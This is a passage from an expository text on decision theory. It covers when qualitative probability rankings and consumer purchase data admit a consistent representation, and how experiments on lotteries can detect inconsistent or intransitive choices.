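Each of the four horses appears once on the likelier side and once on the other. If a probability fitted all three judgements, adding the three inequalities would make the total probability of the four horses greater than itself. De Finetti's axiom is enough to expose this contradiction, because it lets us add horse 3 to both sides of the first judgement. The result is a strict cycle in which "1 or 3" is likelier than "2 or 3", which is likelier than 4, which is likelier than "1 or 3".

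Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg answered de Finetti's question in 1959 with a ranking of five states that satisfies his axiom but fits no probability. It contains these four judgements, which Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, set out as follows:

| Likelier | Less likely | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 2, 4 or 5 | (1, −1, 1, −1, −1) |
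| 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | (−1, 1, 0, 1, −1) |
| 2 or 5 | 3 or 4 | (0, 1, −1, −1, 1) |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | (0, −1, 0, 1, 1) |

The vectors sum to zero, so no probability fits all four judgements. De Finetti's axiom doesn't expose this contradiction, because the sum of any two of the vectors contains a 2 or a −2. For instance, the first two add up to (0, 0, 1, 0, −2), which would compare horse 3 with two copies of horse 5, but no event contains a horse twice. Similarly, independence doesn't expose the contradiction in the Allais-type choices that would have needed a lottery with negative probabilities.

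*On the Existence of Extremal Cones and Comparative Probability Orderings* (Marshall, 2005) describes how to build a complete ranking around these judgements. We start with a probability that makes the two sides of each row equal, and then break the ties. Here the five horses have probabilities of 8/28, 7/28, 6/28, 4/28 and 3/28. (Marshall prints 8/24, 7/24, 4/24, 3/24 and 2/24 for this example, but these don't make the two sides equal in either of the last two rows.) The only ties are the four pairs in the table and the pairs we get by adding the same horses to both sides of a row. We break each tie in the direction the table shows. Every other comparison agrees with the starting probability, so the bettor's ranking looks reasonable almost everywhere.

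The contradiction becomes a cycle if we allow several tickets on the same horse. Suppose each ticket pays the same prize if its horse wins, and the bettor starts with one ticket for every horse in every "less likely" group. She then swaps each group's tickets, one group at a time, for tickets on the group she finds more likely.

| Tickets on horse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
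| Exchange 2, 4 and 5 for 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange 1 and 5 for 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Exchange 3 and 4 for 2 and 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange 2 for 4 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If she judges each exchange without regard to her other tickets, every exchange is an improvement, yet she ends with the tickets she started with. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) proves more generally that a probability fits a ranking of events if and only if a suitable extension of the ranking to whole-number vectors has no cycle.

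### The longest cancellation condition

*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) presents the theorem of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg as the basis of the most common approach to axiomatizing comparative probability. They replaced de Finetti's single axiom with an infinite list of cancellation conditions, which together are necessary and sufficient for some probability measure to match the comparisons.

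Fishburn asked how many of the conditions one has to check. The mth condition, Cₘ, says that no m different judgements have difference vectors that sum to zero when we multiply each by some positive whole number. He showed that transitivity and de Finetti's axiom imply C₂ and C₃, so C₄ is the first condition that adds anything. His f(n) is the smallest k such that a probability fits every ranking of n states that satisfies C₄ up to Cₖ. Equivalently, each ranking that fits no probability has a smallest contradiction, and f(n) is the size of the largest of these. With four or fewer states, a probability fits every ranking, so there are no contradictions.

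For n of at least 5, n − 1 ≤ f(n) ≤ n + 1.

The upper bound comes from the same argument as the bound for lotteries. With n states, the difference vectors lie in n-dimensional space, so by Carathéodory's theorem at most n + 1 of them are needed to produce zero. The limit is one higher than for lotteries because the entries of a difference vector for events needn't sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every state's probability can change the ranking, since events with more states gain more.

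A ranking might never reach this limit. It must compare every pair of events, so it contains many judgements outside any given contradiction, and some of these may produce a smaller contradiction. Fishburn proved the lower bound with a much harder construction. With five states, he showed, the largest of these smallest contradictions has four judgements, which equals the lower bound. His conjecture was that the lower bound is exact for every larger number of states too.

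Conder and Slinko checked the first cases by computer. With the states numbered from most to least likely, there are 546 rankings of the events that five states can form, and 30 of them match no probability distribution. With six states there are 169,444 rankings, and 45,257 match none. All but 270 of these 45,257 contain a contradiction among four judgements, and the other 270 contain a contradiction among five. So f(6) = 5, as Fishburn expected.

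The conjecture fails with seven states. Conder and Slinko give the states probabilities in the proportions 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11, which makes the two sides of each row below equally likely. They then break each tie in the direction shown.

| Likelier | Less likely | Total on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 49 |
| 1 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 46 |
| 1 or 3 | 2, 6 or 7 | 51 |
| 4, 5 or 7 | 1 or 2 | 52 |
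| 2, 4 or 6 | 1, 3 or 7 | 62 |
| 1, 3 or 6 | 2, 4 or 5 | 66 |
| 2, 4 or 7 | 3, 5 or 6 | 58 |

Every state appears equally often on both sides, so the seven judgements are inconsistent. Any six of the difference vectors are linearly independent, so no smaller set of judgements from the table is inconsistent. A contradiction also can't include a judgement that isn't a broken tie. Such a judgement has a positive score under the original probabilities, and broken ties have a score of zero, so any sum that includes such a judgement has a positive score and can't be zero. The smallest contradiction in this ranking therefore has seven judgements, so f(7) is at least 7.

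The tie-breaking method can't show that f(7) is 8. All the vectors in such a contradiction have a score of zero under the original probabilities, so they lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and at most n of them are needed. A ranking can require n + 1 only if it contradicts every probability, including those that tie events the ranking separates. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, explains the difference using bets. Someone who thinks one event likelier than another should accept a bet that pays her 1 if only the first occurs and costs her 1 if only the second does. With a tie-broken ranking, she would accept a set of bets that together pay nothing in any state, whereas with a ranking that contradicts every probability even when ties are allowed, she would accept a set that loses money in every state. Such a loss is possible in 5,202 of the six-state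 rankings that Conder and Slinko counted, but is impossible with five states.

Later work raised the lower bound for more states. Slinko's survey, revised in 2008, reports that Conder found contradictions of size n for every n from 7 to 13. Marshall proved that contradictions of size p exist for every prime p above 131 that satisfies a number-theoretic condition, which holds for 1,725 of the 1,842 primes between 132 and 16,000. To build his difference vectors, he starts with a list that has a 1 in position k if k is the remainder of a perfect square after division by p, and a −1 otherwise. He then shifts the list one place at a time and changes a few entries. The 1s and −1s are spread so evenly that other combinations of the vectors rarely contain only 1s, −1s and 0s, so they create no unwanted ties.

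| Number of states | f(n) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 7 to 13 | n or n + 1 |
| Primes covered by Marshall's theorem | n or n + 1 |
| Other numbers above 13 | n − 1, n or n + 1 |

Conder and Slinko conjecture that f(n) = n for all n ≥ 7. In the survey, Slinko still lists whether f(7) is 7 or 8 as an open problem.

### Judgements that count more than once

A judgement may have to count several times before the states cancel, but f(n) counts it only once, as the bound for lotteries does.

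A second function, f†(n), counts every copy of a repeated judgement. It equals f(n) for five and six states, but f†(7) is at least 8. Conder and Slinko prove this with another ranking of seven states, in which the vectors sum to zero only when six judgements are used once and the seventh twice.

Carathéodory's theorem limits the number of different vectors but not the size of their weights, so the bound of n + 1 doesn't apply to f†(n). Conder and Slinko attribute an upper bound of n! to a remark that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg made without proof. A factorial is unsurprising because one can calculate the weights as determinants, and an n × n determinant is a sum of n! products, each of which is 1, −1 or 0 here.

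The smallest contradictions found so far involve little repetition. Fishburn showed that if the smallest contradiction has four judgements, each counts once, and that if it has five, either each counts once or one of them counts twice.

### Purchases and revealed preference

Economists also look for cycles in what people buy. A consumer with a fixed budget chooses a bundle of goods at given prices. If she buys bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, she reveals a preference for x over y. The weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, excludes cycles of length two. The strong axiom excludes cycles of any length. Ville in 1946 and Houthakker in 1950 showed that a preference relation can account for a consumer's demand if and only if that demand satisfies the strong axiom.

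The following purchases satisfy the weak axiom but not the strong one. The quantities equal the chances, in sixths, in the earlier cycle of six lotteries. Prices and quantities are listed in the order bread, cheese, fruit, and the basket after week 6 is week 1's.

| Week | Prices ($) | Units bought | Spent ($) | Cost of the next week's basket ($) | Cheapest of the other four baskets ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
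| 1 | 2, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 6 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 1, 2 | 14 | 13 | 15 |

Each week the consumer could have afforded the next week's basket, with a dollar to spare, but none of the other four. Her purchases therefore form a cycle of length six but no shorter cycle.

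If we leave out any one week, some utility function fits the other five. This follows from a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967, which uses a third axiom, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). GARP allows a cycle only if each bundle in it costs exactly as much as the one the consumer bought instead. By Afriat's theorem, a list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the theorem and its extensions.

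### Why two goods are simpler

Rose proved in 1958 that with two goods, the weak axiom of revealed preference implies the strong one. So if a consumer's choices between two goods contain a cycle, they contain one of length two.

With the first good on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, each budget is a downward-sloping line through the bundle the consumer bought. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a cycle, but no two of them do.

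1. She could have afforded x₂ when she bought x₁, so x₂ is on or below line 1. She could not have afforded x₁ when she bought x₂, or those two would form a cycle, so x₁ is above line 2.
2. Line 1 is therefore at least as high as line 2 at x₂ and strictly higher at x₁. Since both lines are straight, line 1 is also higher everywhere between those two bundles.
3. In the same way, line 2 is at least as high as line 3 from x₂ to x₃, and line 3 is at least as high as line 1 from x₃ to x₁.
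4. Look at the bundle with the middle amount of the first good. It belongs to all three stretches, so at that point line 1 is at least as high as line 2, line 2 as line 3, and line 3 as line 1. But the line through this bundle is strictly higher than the next line in the cycle, which is impossible.

Step 4 is Helly's theorem on a line, where all the stretches share a point if every two of them meet. With three goods, the budgets are planes above a floor that shows the amounts of the first two goods. The three stretches can be the sides of a triangle on the floor, so every two meet but no point is on all three. Gale showed in 1960 that the weak axiom doesn't imply the strong one for three goods.

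### No bound with three goods

The six baskets above contain the same total number of units, so they lie in a plane, where they form a hexagon. Each week, the consumer could afford the basket at the next corner but none of the other four. More generally, suppose n baskets of equal total size lie at the corners of a regular polygon. Through each corner there is a line that separates the next corner from the rest. We can choose nearly equal prices so that this line is the budget's limit in the plane and the next corner is affordable. The consumer's n purchases then form a cycle of length n and no shorter one, so three goods are enough for a minimal contradiction of any size.

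A demand function records what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. In 1953, Samuelson asked whether excluding cycles up to some length k, which could depend on the number of goods, would exclude all cycles in a demand function. Shafer showed in 1977 that it would not for three goods. For any k, some demand function has a shortest cycle longer than k, even though the function contains infinitely many purchases that might shorten a long cycle. No fixed number of purchases is therefore always enough to expose an inconsistent consumer, even if the experimenter can choose the budgets.

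Peters and Wakker (1996), in *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities*, extend Shafer's result to four or more goods. They require the consumer to buy some of every good at some prices, because adding a fourth good that she never buys would still leave a problem with three goods. They must therefore ensure that the new purchases don't create a shorter cycle.

The method converts the new fourth good into units of the third good at a declining rate. For example, x units of the fourth good might count as ln(1 + x) units of the third, so one unit counts as 0.69 and two units count as 1.10.

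1. Take a budget for four goods and convert each affordable bundle into a bundle of three goods. Because the rate declines, the resulting set has a curved boundary.
2. Find an ordinary budget for three goods that contains this set and from which the original demand function chooses a bundle inside it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that there is such a bundle, and the weak axiom shows that there is only one.
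3. The new demand function buys the first two goods in the amounts in that bundle. It divides the remaining money between the third and fourth goods so as to get the most converted units. If the third good costs three times as much as the fourth, and she has enough money, she buys two units of the fourth.

Any cycle in the new demand function converts into a cycle of the same length or shorter in the original one, so the extension can't create a cycle shorter than the shortest original one. Peters and Wakker also convert each original cycle into a new one of the same length by adding a small fixed amount of the fourth good to every bundle and removing the equivalent amount of the third. The shortest cycle therefore has the same length in both functions, and repeating the method adds as many goods as we like.

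### What linearity does

The six baskets here have the same numbers as the six lotteries in the earlier cycle, but for the lotteries the first and fourth preferences already contradict each other. For the baskets, the corresponding purchases show only that the consumer preferred an extra unit of bread to an extra unit of cheese in week 1, and the reverse in week 4. These two choices can be consistent, because the baskets she chose between had one unit of fruit in week 1 and three in week 4, and she might like cheese better when she has plenty of fruit.

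If her utility had to be a sum of fixed amounts per unit of each good, her first and fourth purchases would contradict each other. With L goods, a minimal contradiction between bundles would then have at most L + 1 comparisons, by the same argument as for events. Expected utility imposes this kind of rule on probabilities. A 1/6 chance of the holiday must add the same amount to the utility of every lottery, because a person never receives two of the prizes together.

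Without linearity, the dimension of the problem grows with the data. Afriat's theorem still gives a linear program, which looks for a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ for every purchase t such that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t − amount spent on purchase t)

for every pair of purchases. Each inequality allows a convex set of solutions, so Helly's theorem applies. But T purchases have 2T unknowns, and the theorem gives a bound of 2T + 1 inequalities, which rises with every purchase. For lotteries, a new comparison between the same m outcomes adds a constraint but no unknowns.

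### Cycles become rarer as goods are added

We can't infer how often cycles occur from the length of the shortest one. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) measure the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. They fix the budgets and suppose that a consumer spends all her money, with every division of it among the goods equally likely. In their example with two budgets, the share is 40/49 (about 82%) for two goods and about 95% for three.

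They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the inconsistent share falls exponentially with the number of goods, K. The share is at most C·e^(−cK), where C is the number of possible cycles among the purchases and c is a positive number that depends on the prices. The theorem requires price ratios to stay within fixed limits and prices to keep varying relative to one another as K grows.

A consumer has the same income in two weeks. Half the goods cost $2 in the first week and $1 in the second, and the other half cost $1 and then $2. Her second basket was affordable in the first week only if she spent at most a third of her money on the goods that had cost $2. A random division of her budget meets this condition a third of the time with two goods, but only 6.5% of the time with 20, because money spread over many goods usually divides fairly evenly between the two halves. A cycle also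 requires her first basket to have been affordable in the second week, which is equally unlikely. The share of random choices that form a cycle is therefore 11% with two goods, 6.7% with four and 0.4% with 20.

In the general proof, every cycle faces a similar obstacle. Each step gives a ratio for every good, which is its price when the consumer bought one bundle over its price when she bought the next, with each price first divided by her income at the time. For any single good, these ratios multiply to one around the cycle. If they vary from good to good, their average across goods must exceed one at some step. The next bundle can be affordable at that step only if she spent an unusually large share of her income on the goods with low ratios. The proportion of possible spending patterns that meet this condition shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, so longer cycles become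 rare too.

The theorem describes what happens with many goods, but it doesn't guarantee that each additional good makes cycles rarer. Crawford and Tian therefore ran simulations with a spread of prices based on the grocery purchases of 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchases, more than 90% of possible choices satisfied GARP once there were 9 goods, and more than 95% once there were 11. With 50 purchases, the share reached 95% at 20 goods. These results depend heavily on how much prices vary. In simulations with 25 purchases, halving the spread of prices raised the number of goods needed to reach 90% from 14 to 42.

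These shares describe random choices, and real shoppers don't divide their money at random. But passing the test with many goods is little evidence that a shopper maximises anything, because almost any behaviour would pass.

Adding assumptions about the utility function makes the test stricter. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of possible choices satisfy GARP. Crawford and Tian also tested additive separability, which divides the goods into groups and requires total utility to be the sum of a separate utility for each group. The share of possible choices that passed fell to 66% with three groups of eight goods and to 0.5% with six groups of four.

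## Designing experiments that can detect inconsistent choices

An experiment can test expected utility only if some possible answers would violate it. For this, the questions have to share outcomes or lotteries. Otherwise expected utility will fit any set of answers, even to thousands of questions. The experimenter must also be able to tell inconsistent preferences from careless answers.

### Questions drawn at random

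Some researchers let a computer draw the lotteries, which stops them from tailoring the questions to a hypothesis. In the procedure of Erev and colleagues (2017), the probabilities come from a fixed list and the prizes from a continuous distribution, so the chance that two questions share a prize is zero.

Lim and Strzalecki prove that, with probability one, expected utility fits any answers to such questions, however many there are. The difference vectors are linearly independent, as in the earlier case of lotteries with no prizes in common, so they can't cancel. One set of utilities that fits assigns 1 to every prize in a lottery the person chose and 0 to every prize in a lottery she refused.

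For example, suppose someone makes these two choices:

| Chosen | Refused |
|---|---|
| $30 for certain | 80% chance of $50, 20% chance of $2 |
| 50% chance of $49, 50% chance of $1 | $31 for certain |

A subject prefers $30 to a lottery over $50 and $2, and prefers a lottery over $49 and $1 to $31. Utilities of 1 for $1, $30 and $49 and 0 for $2, $31 and $50 fit both choices. These utilities are absurd, but excluding them requires an extra assumption, such as that more money is always better. Under that assumption, the lottery over $50 and $2 dominates the lottery over $49 and $1, so transitivity implies that she prefers $30 to $31, which contradicts the assumption. This contradiction uses dominance and transitivity but not independence, so it is not evidence of an Allais-type failure.

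In 2021, Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, which follows the procedure of Erev and colleagues. Real prizes are rounded, so two questions could share prizes by chance. To see whether this matters, Lim and Strzalecki selected the questions that offer two simple lotteries with stated probabilities and the 4,741 subjects who answered at least two of them. Each subject saw each question five times, and her majority answer counted as her choice.

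| Theory | Subjects whose questions could reveal a violation | Subjects who violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility, increasing in money | 2,035 | 414 |
| Expected utility, increasing and concave | 4,335 | 1,791 |

If utility need not increase with money, no subject could have violated expected utility. If it must, 20% of the subjects who could violate the theory did. The figure falls to 9% (92 of 1,024) when we count only questions that a subject answered the same way all five times. Some of the 20% may therefore reflect wavering, although people may also be more consistent on easier questions. There is also little data on each person, since 94% of the subjects answered only two or three of these questions.

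To make inconsistent choices detectable, an experiment can use the same few outcomes in many questions. Each question offers two lotteries, and its difference vector is the chosen lottery's probabilities minus the other's. With m outcomes, these vectors lie in m − 1 dimensions, so any m of them are linearly dependent, which means that some weights, not all zero, make them sum to zero. If a weight is negative, the opposite answer to that question reverses the vector and makes the weight positive. Any m questions therefore have at least one set of answers that no utilities fit.

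Asking more questions about the same prizes makes the test much stricter. With three prizes, the utilities that sum to zero form a plane, and each question divides it with a line through the origin. Ten such lines create at most 20 sectors, and all the utilities in a sector lead to the same answers. So at most 20 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten questions fit expected utility, whereas all 1,024 would fit if the questions shared no prizes.

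Experimenters still have to place their questions where they think expected utility will fail. Allais's step of ten to one detects indifference curves that fan out only if the step's slope lies between the slopes of the subject's curves in the two places he tests. With a step of a hundred to one, the subject might choose the riskier lottery both times.

### Random errors that look like violations

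People often change their answers when they see a question again. Economists commonly model this by adding a random error to the expected utility of each lottery and assuming that the person chooses the lottery with the higher total. The errors are independent and have the same distribution for every lottery.

This model can imitate the certainty effect, which Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979. The first four lotteries in the table are theirs, with prizes of 0, 3 and 4 units. Lim and Strzalecki propose the last one.

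| Lottery | chance of 0 | chance of 3 | chance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| S1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| S2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Modified R1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

R2 gives R1 with probability ¼ and otherwise nothing, and S2 gives S1 with probability ¼ and otherwise nothing. By independence, a person should prefer R2 to S2 if and only if they prefer R1 to S1. But only 20% of subjects chose R1 over S1, while 65% chose R2 over S2.

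Suppose a person's utility equals the prize. The expected utility of R1 exceeds that of S1 by 3.20 − 3 = 0.20, and that of R2 exceeds that of S2 by 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. Mixing makes the gap a quarter as large, so errors reverse her second choice more often. In a common version of the model, she chooses the risky lottery with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/s)), where s measures the size of the errors. If s is 0.1, she chooses R1 88% of the time and R2 62% of the time. If her utility for the prize of 3 is instead 3.4, the gaps are −0.20 and −0.05, and she chooses R1 12% of the time and R2 38% of the time. This shift is in the direction Kahneman and Tversky found, even though her underlying preferences satisfy every axiom.

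Noise of this kind probably doesn't explain their whole result. It never makes a person choose the lottery with the lower expected utility more than half the time, so even if people differ in their utilities, it could raise the share choosing R2 to at most 60%, which is the original 20% plus half of everyone else. The reported 65% is only slightly higher.

The modified R1 removes the problem. R1 − S1 is now (0.05, −0.25, 0.20), the same as R2 − S2. The two gaps in expected utility are therefore equal for every utility function, and both are 0.05 if utility equals the prize. Equal gaps with the same noise produce equal shares, so expected utility plus noise can't explain a difference between the shares beyond sampling error. The same is true of Allais's pairs, which also have equal difference vectors.

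The protection applies to shares, not to individual answers. With s at 0.1, the person whose utility equals the prize chooses the modified R1 and then S2 about 24% of the time, and S1 and then R2 equally often, so nearly half of her pairs of answers are inconsistent. An experimenter should look for an imbalance between the two kinds of inconsistency rather than count inconsistent people.

The argument also assumes that the noise is the same for every lottery. If people judge a sure prize more accurately than a gamble, the shares can differ even though the gaps are equal. Some people who violate expected utility also pass the test. In the version of prospect theory that Lim and Strzalecki simulate, this happens along a curve of parameter values, and repeating the test with slightly different lotteries moves the curve.

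### What the shares of a population can show

Experiments often report only the share of people who chose each lottery. The natural theory for such data is random expected utility, in which each person has her own utility function. The share choosing p over q is the share of people for whom p has the higher expected utility. If the difference vectors of two questions point in the same direction, the same people prefer p to q in both, so the share choosing p must be the same in both.

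Three questions can conflict even if no two of their vectors are parallel. Suppose that

p₃ − q₃ = λ₁(p₁ − q₁) + λ₂(p₂ − q₂), with λ₁ and λ₂ not negative,

and let ρᵢ be the share that prefers pᵢ to qᵢ. Lim and Strzalecki show that the shares must satisfy an inequality they call triangulation:

ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 1 ≤ ρ₃ ≤ ρ₁ + ρ₂.

At least a fraction ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 1 of the population prefers both p₁ and p₂ to their alternatives. Everyone in this group must also prefer p₃ to its alternative, so ρ₃ must be at least ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 1. Nobody can prefer p₃ without preferring p₁ or p₂, so ρ₃ can't exceed ρ₁ + ρ₂.

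In the earlier list of three choices, for example, someone who prefers $1 million to an 80% chance of $5 million, and $5 million to nothing, must also prefer a 50% chance of $1 million to a 35% chance of $5 million. If 70% of people have the first preference and 95% have the second, at least 65% have both and so must have the third.

A similar inequality holds when one difference vector is a combination of k − 1 others. The share ρₖ must be at most the sum of the other shares, and at least that sum minus k − 2. With up to four questions, shares that satisfy all these inequalities always fit random expected utility, but with five they may not. In Lim and Strzalecki's counterexample, people compare each of five lotteries with a lottery that gives the same three prizes equal chances. The table gives the chances in twelfths.

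| Lottery | prize a | prize b | prize c | Share preferring it to the even lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1/3 |
| P2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2/3 |
| P3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| P4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2/3 |
| P5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1/3 |

Every inequality holds, because any two shares sum to at least 2/3 and at most 4/3, so they allow any third share between 1/3 and 2/3. Combinations of more than two shares allow even more. Yet no population has these preferences:

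1. The difference vectors of P1 and P5 are both positive combinations of those of P2 and P3. Everyone who prefers P2 and P3 to the even lottery must therefore prefer P1 and P5 to it as well.
2. At least a third of people prefer both P2 and P3. Only a third prefer P1 and only a third prefer P5, so these must all be the same people.
3. The vector of P4 is a positive combination of those of P1 and P5, so nobody can prefer P4 without preferring P1 or P5. At most a third of people can therefore prefer P4, but the table says that two-thirds do.

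Each inequality covers only one combination of questions, while this argument links three. The exact test checks whether the shares are a weighted average of the sets of answers that fit expected utility. The five questions here have only ten such sets, so the test is a small linear program. If the questions share no prizes, every set of answers fits expected utility, so any shares fit too.

### Letting a computer find the questions

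Allais found his lotteries by intuition. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) instead use a model that predicts choices. They search for small sets of questions on which no utility function can match the model's predictions.

The search is a game between a falsifier and the theory. The falsifier proposes questions, and the theory is fitted as closely as possible to the model's predictions. The falsifier then adjusts the prizes and probabilities step by step to make the best fit worse. An alternative procedure starts from one question and looks for a nearby one where expected utility requires the same choice but the model predicts a different one.

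The procedures recovered known anomalies when applied to choices simulated from prospect theory. Mullainathan and Rambachan then trained a neural network on nearly 10,000 questions from Peterson and colleagues. The search found Allais's pattern again, and others they had not seen in earlier research. When they put some of the generated questions to new participants for real money, the participants violated expected utility about as often as people do in Allais's problem.

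Lim and Strzalecki doubt that a network can learn about violations of expected utility from questions to which any answers would be consistent with it. Their theorem, however, allows any utilities, even ones that rank $30 above $31, whereas Mullainathan and Rambachan's search requires utility to increase with money. A network trained on many prizes can also generalise to similar ones. These assumptions connect questions that share no prizes, but they also make the network's anomalies partly guesswork, so the new experiment is the better evidence.

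The two teams disagree about what a typical anomaly looks like. Mullainathan and Rambachan sort 96–98% of their most anomalous pairs of questions into three categories. In one, the strict dominance effect, a person prefers p to q. Mixing p with its own best prize and q with its own worst prize should strengthen that preference, but she now chooses the mixture with q.

Lim and Strzalecki instead simulated their 749,700 pairs of choices with a grid search, which covers every pair of questions about 50 lotteries built from five prizes and five probabilities. They used the same version of prospect theory as Mullainathan and Rambachan, but without noise, and counted a pair as an anomaly if no increasing utility function fits both choices. The table gives the range of anomaly counts across the sets of parameters.

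| | Three sets of parameters from earlier research | Four sets chosen to produce many anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| All anomalies | 293 to 834 | 2,098 to 2,702 |
| In any one of the three categories | 0 | 0 to 268 |
| Violate a combination of dominance and ordinary independence | 18 to 62 | 394 to 1,957 |
| Violate a combination of dominance and strong independence | 293 to 828 | 2,044 to 2,702 |

The three categories covered none of the anomalies for realistic parameters. For the other parameters, Lim and Strzalecki put the categories' combined share of anomalies at about 10%. Each category alone covers roughly that share, so the total is right only if the categories overlap heavily. A category based on strong independence covers nearly all anomalies. It allows us to move a difference vector anywhere among the lotteries and rescale it before applying dominance.

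Lim and Strzalecki attribute the disagreement mainly to noise. Mullainathan and Rambachan add random errors to the simulated choices, which makes some pairs of questions more anomalous than others, and then examine only the most extreme pairs. Lim and Strzalecki call this a biased sample. The methods also differ in how they search for lotteries and whether they approximate the utility function. Lim and Strzalecki don't know how much the approximation matters.

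The grid search also shows how much the choice of questions matters. With lotteries drawn by Erev and colleagues' procedure, the three realistic sets of parameters produced only two or three anomalies each among the same number of pairs.

### An experiment on cycles

Reusing whole lotteries in several choices also makes a contradiction possible, even if no two lotteries share a prize, because the difference vectors between lotteries around a cycle sum to zero.

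To find a cycle, an experimenter has to follow each person through all three choices, because majority choices can form a cycle even when nobody's own preferences do. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the standard example, in which three equally large groups rank the options X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. These rankings follow the same pattern as those of the three potential partners by intelligence, wealth and looks. Two-thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

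Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to provoke individual cycles. They started from a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. One of their sets has these equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

If we draw a prize from each lottery independently, X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the likelier winner therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

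Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 such sets, including a control set. The students made all 33 choices between pairs of lotteries and repeated them later. In between, they ranked the three lotteries in each set and did an unrelated task. Each student played out one randomly drawn question for real money.

Excluding the control set, 26.5% of the patterns were cycles, which is close to the 25% expected from someone who tosses a coin for every choice. But the students weren't tossing coins, since they gave the same answer in both rounds 68% of the time. The share of cycles also varied between sets, from 18% to 59% for the set in the table, and it was 6% in the control set.

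Noisy choices can produce cycles more often than choices made by coin toss. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, calculate limits on how often cycles occur under two procedures. In random sampling, a person imagines a new draw from each lottery for every comparison and picks the lottery with the higher prize. In random ordering, she draws one of several transitive rankings for every comparison.

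| Procedure | Highest probability of any cycle | Highest probability of a cycle in one given direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 8/27 (29.6%) | 1/4 |
| Random ordering | 1/3 | 8/27 |

Random sampling from the lotteries in the table reaches the limit of 8/27. The choices form a cycle that follows the likelier winner with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 = 20/81, and the reverse cycle with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/81, for a total of 24/81 = 8/27. Butler and Pogrebna give 8/27 as the overall limit for random ordering too, but Rubinstein and Segal prove that it is 1/3. The three rankings from Si's example reach this limit, since 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3. The limits hold for each person, so they also hold for any mixture of people.

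The 59% rate is far above both limits, and the cycles went in the unexpected direction. Birnbaum (2020) tabulates the answers in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*. In the first round, 59 students preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, and nobody had the opposite cycle. Random sampling would have produced the students' cycle only 5% of the time.

Occasional mistakes don't explain the 59 cycles either. Suppose that all the students had transitive preferences and made independent mistakes, each with a probability below one half. Three transitive patterns differ from the observed cycle in only one choice. Whatever a student's true ranking, producing the cycle takes one more mistake than producing at least one of these patterns, so the cycle can't be more likely than the three patterns together. But only 19 students gave any of the three.

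The rankings of all three lotteries provide another check. Under random ordering, a person who ranks Y first must also rank Y above Z in the same draw, so the share that ranks Y first can't exceed the share that prefers Y to Z. In the pairs, 35.5% of answers favoured Y over Z, but students ranked Y first 48.5% of the time. The students' answers therefore depended on which other lotteries were available. (Butler and Pogrebna's table gives Y's limit as 28.5%, which is the limit for X, but this error doesn't affect their conclusion.)

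The results were sensitive to small changes in the prizes. Butler and Pogrebna also used a set in which X paid £15, £15 or £5 and Z paid £30, £3 or £3, with Y unchanged. The number of cycles over both rounds fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

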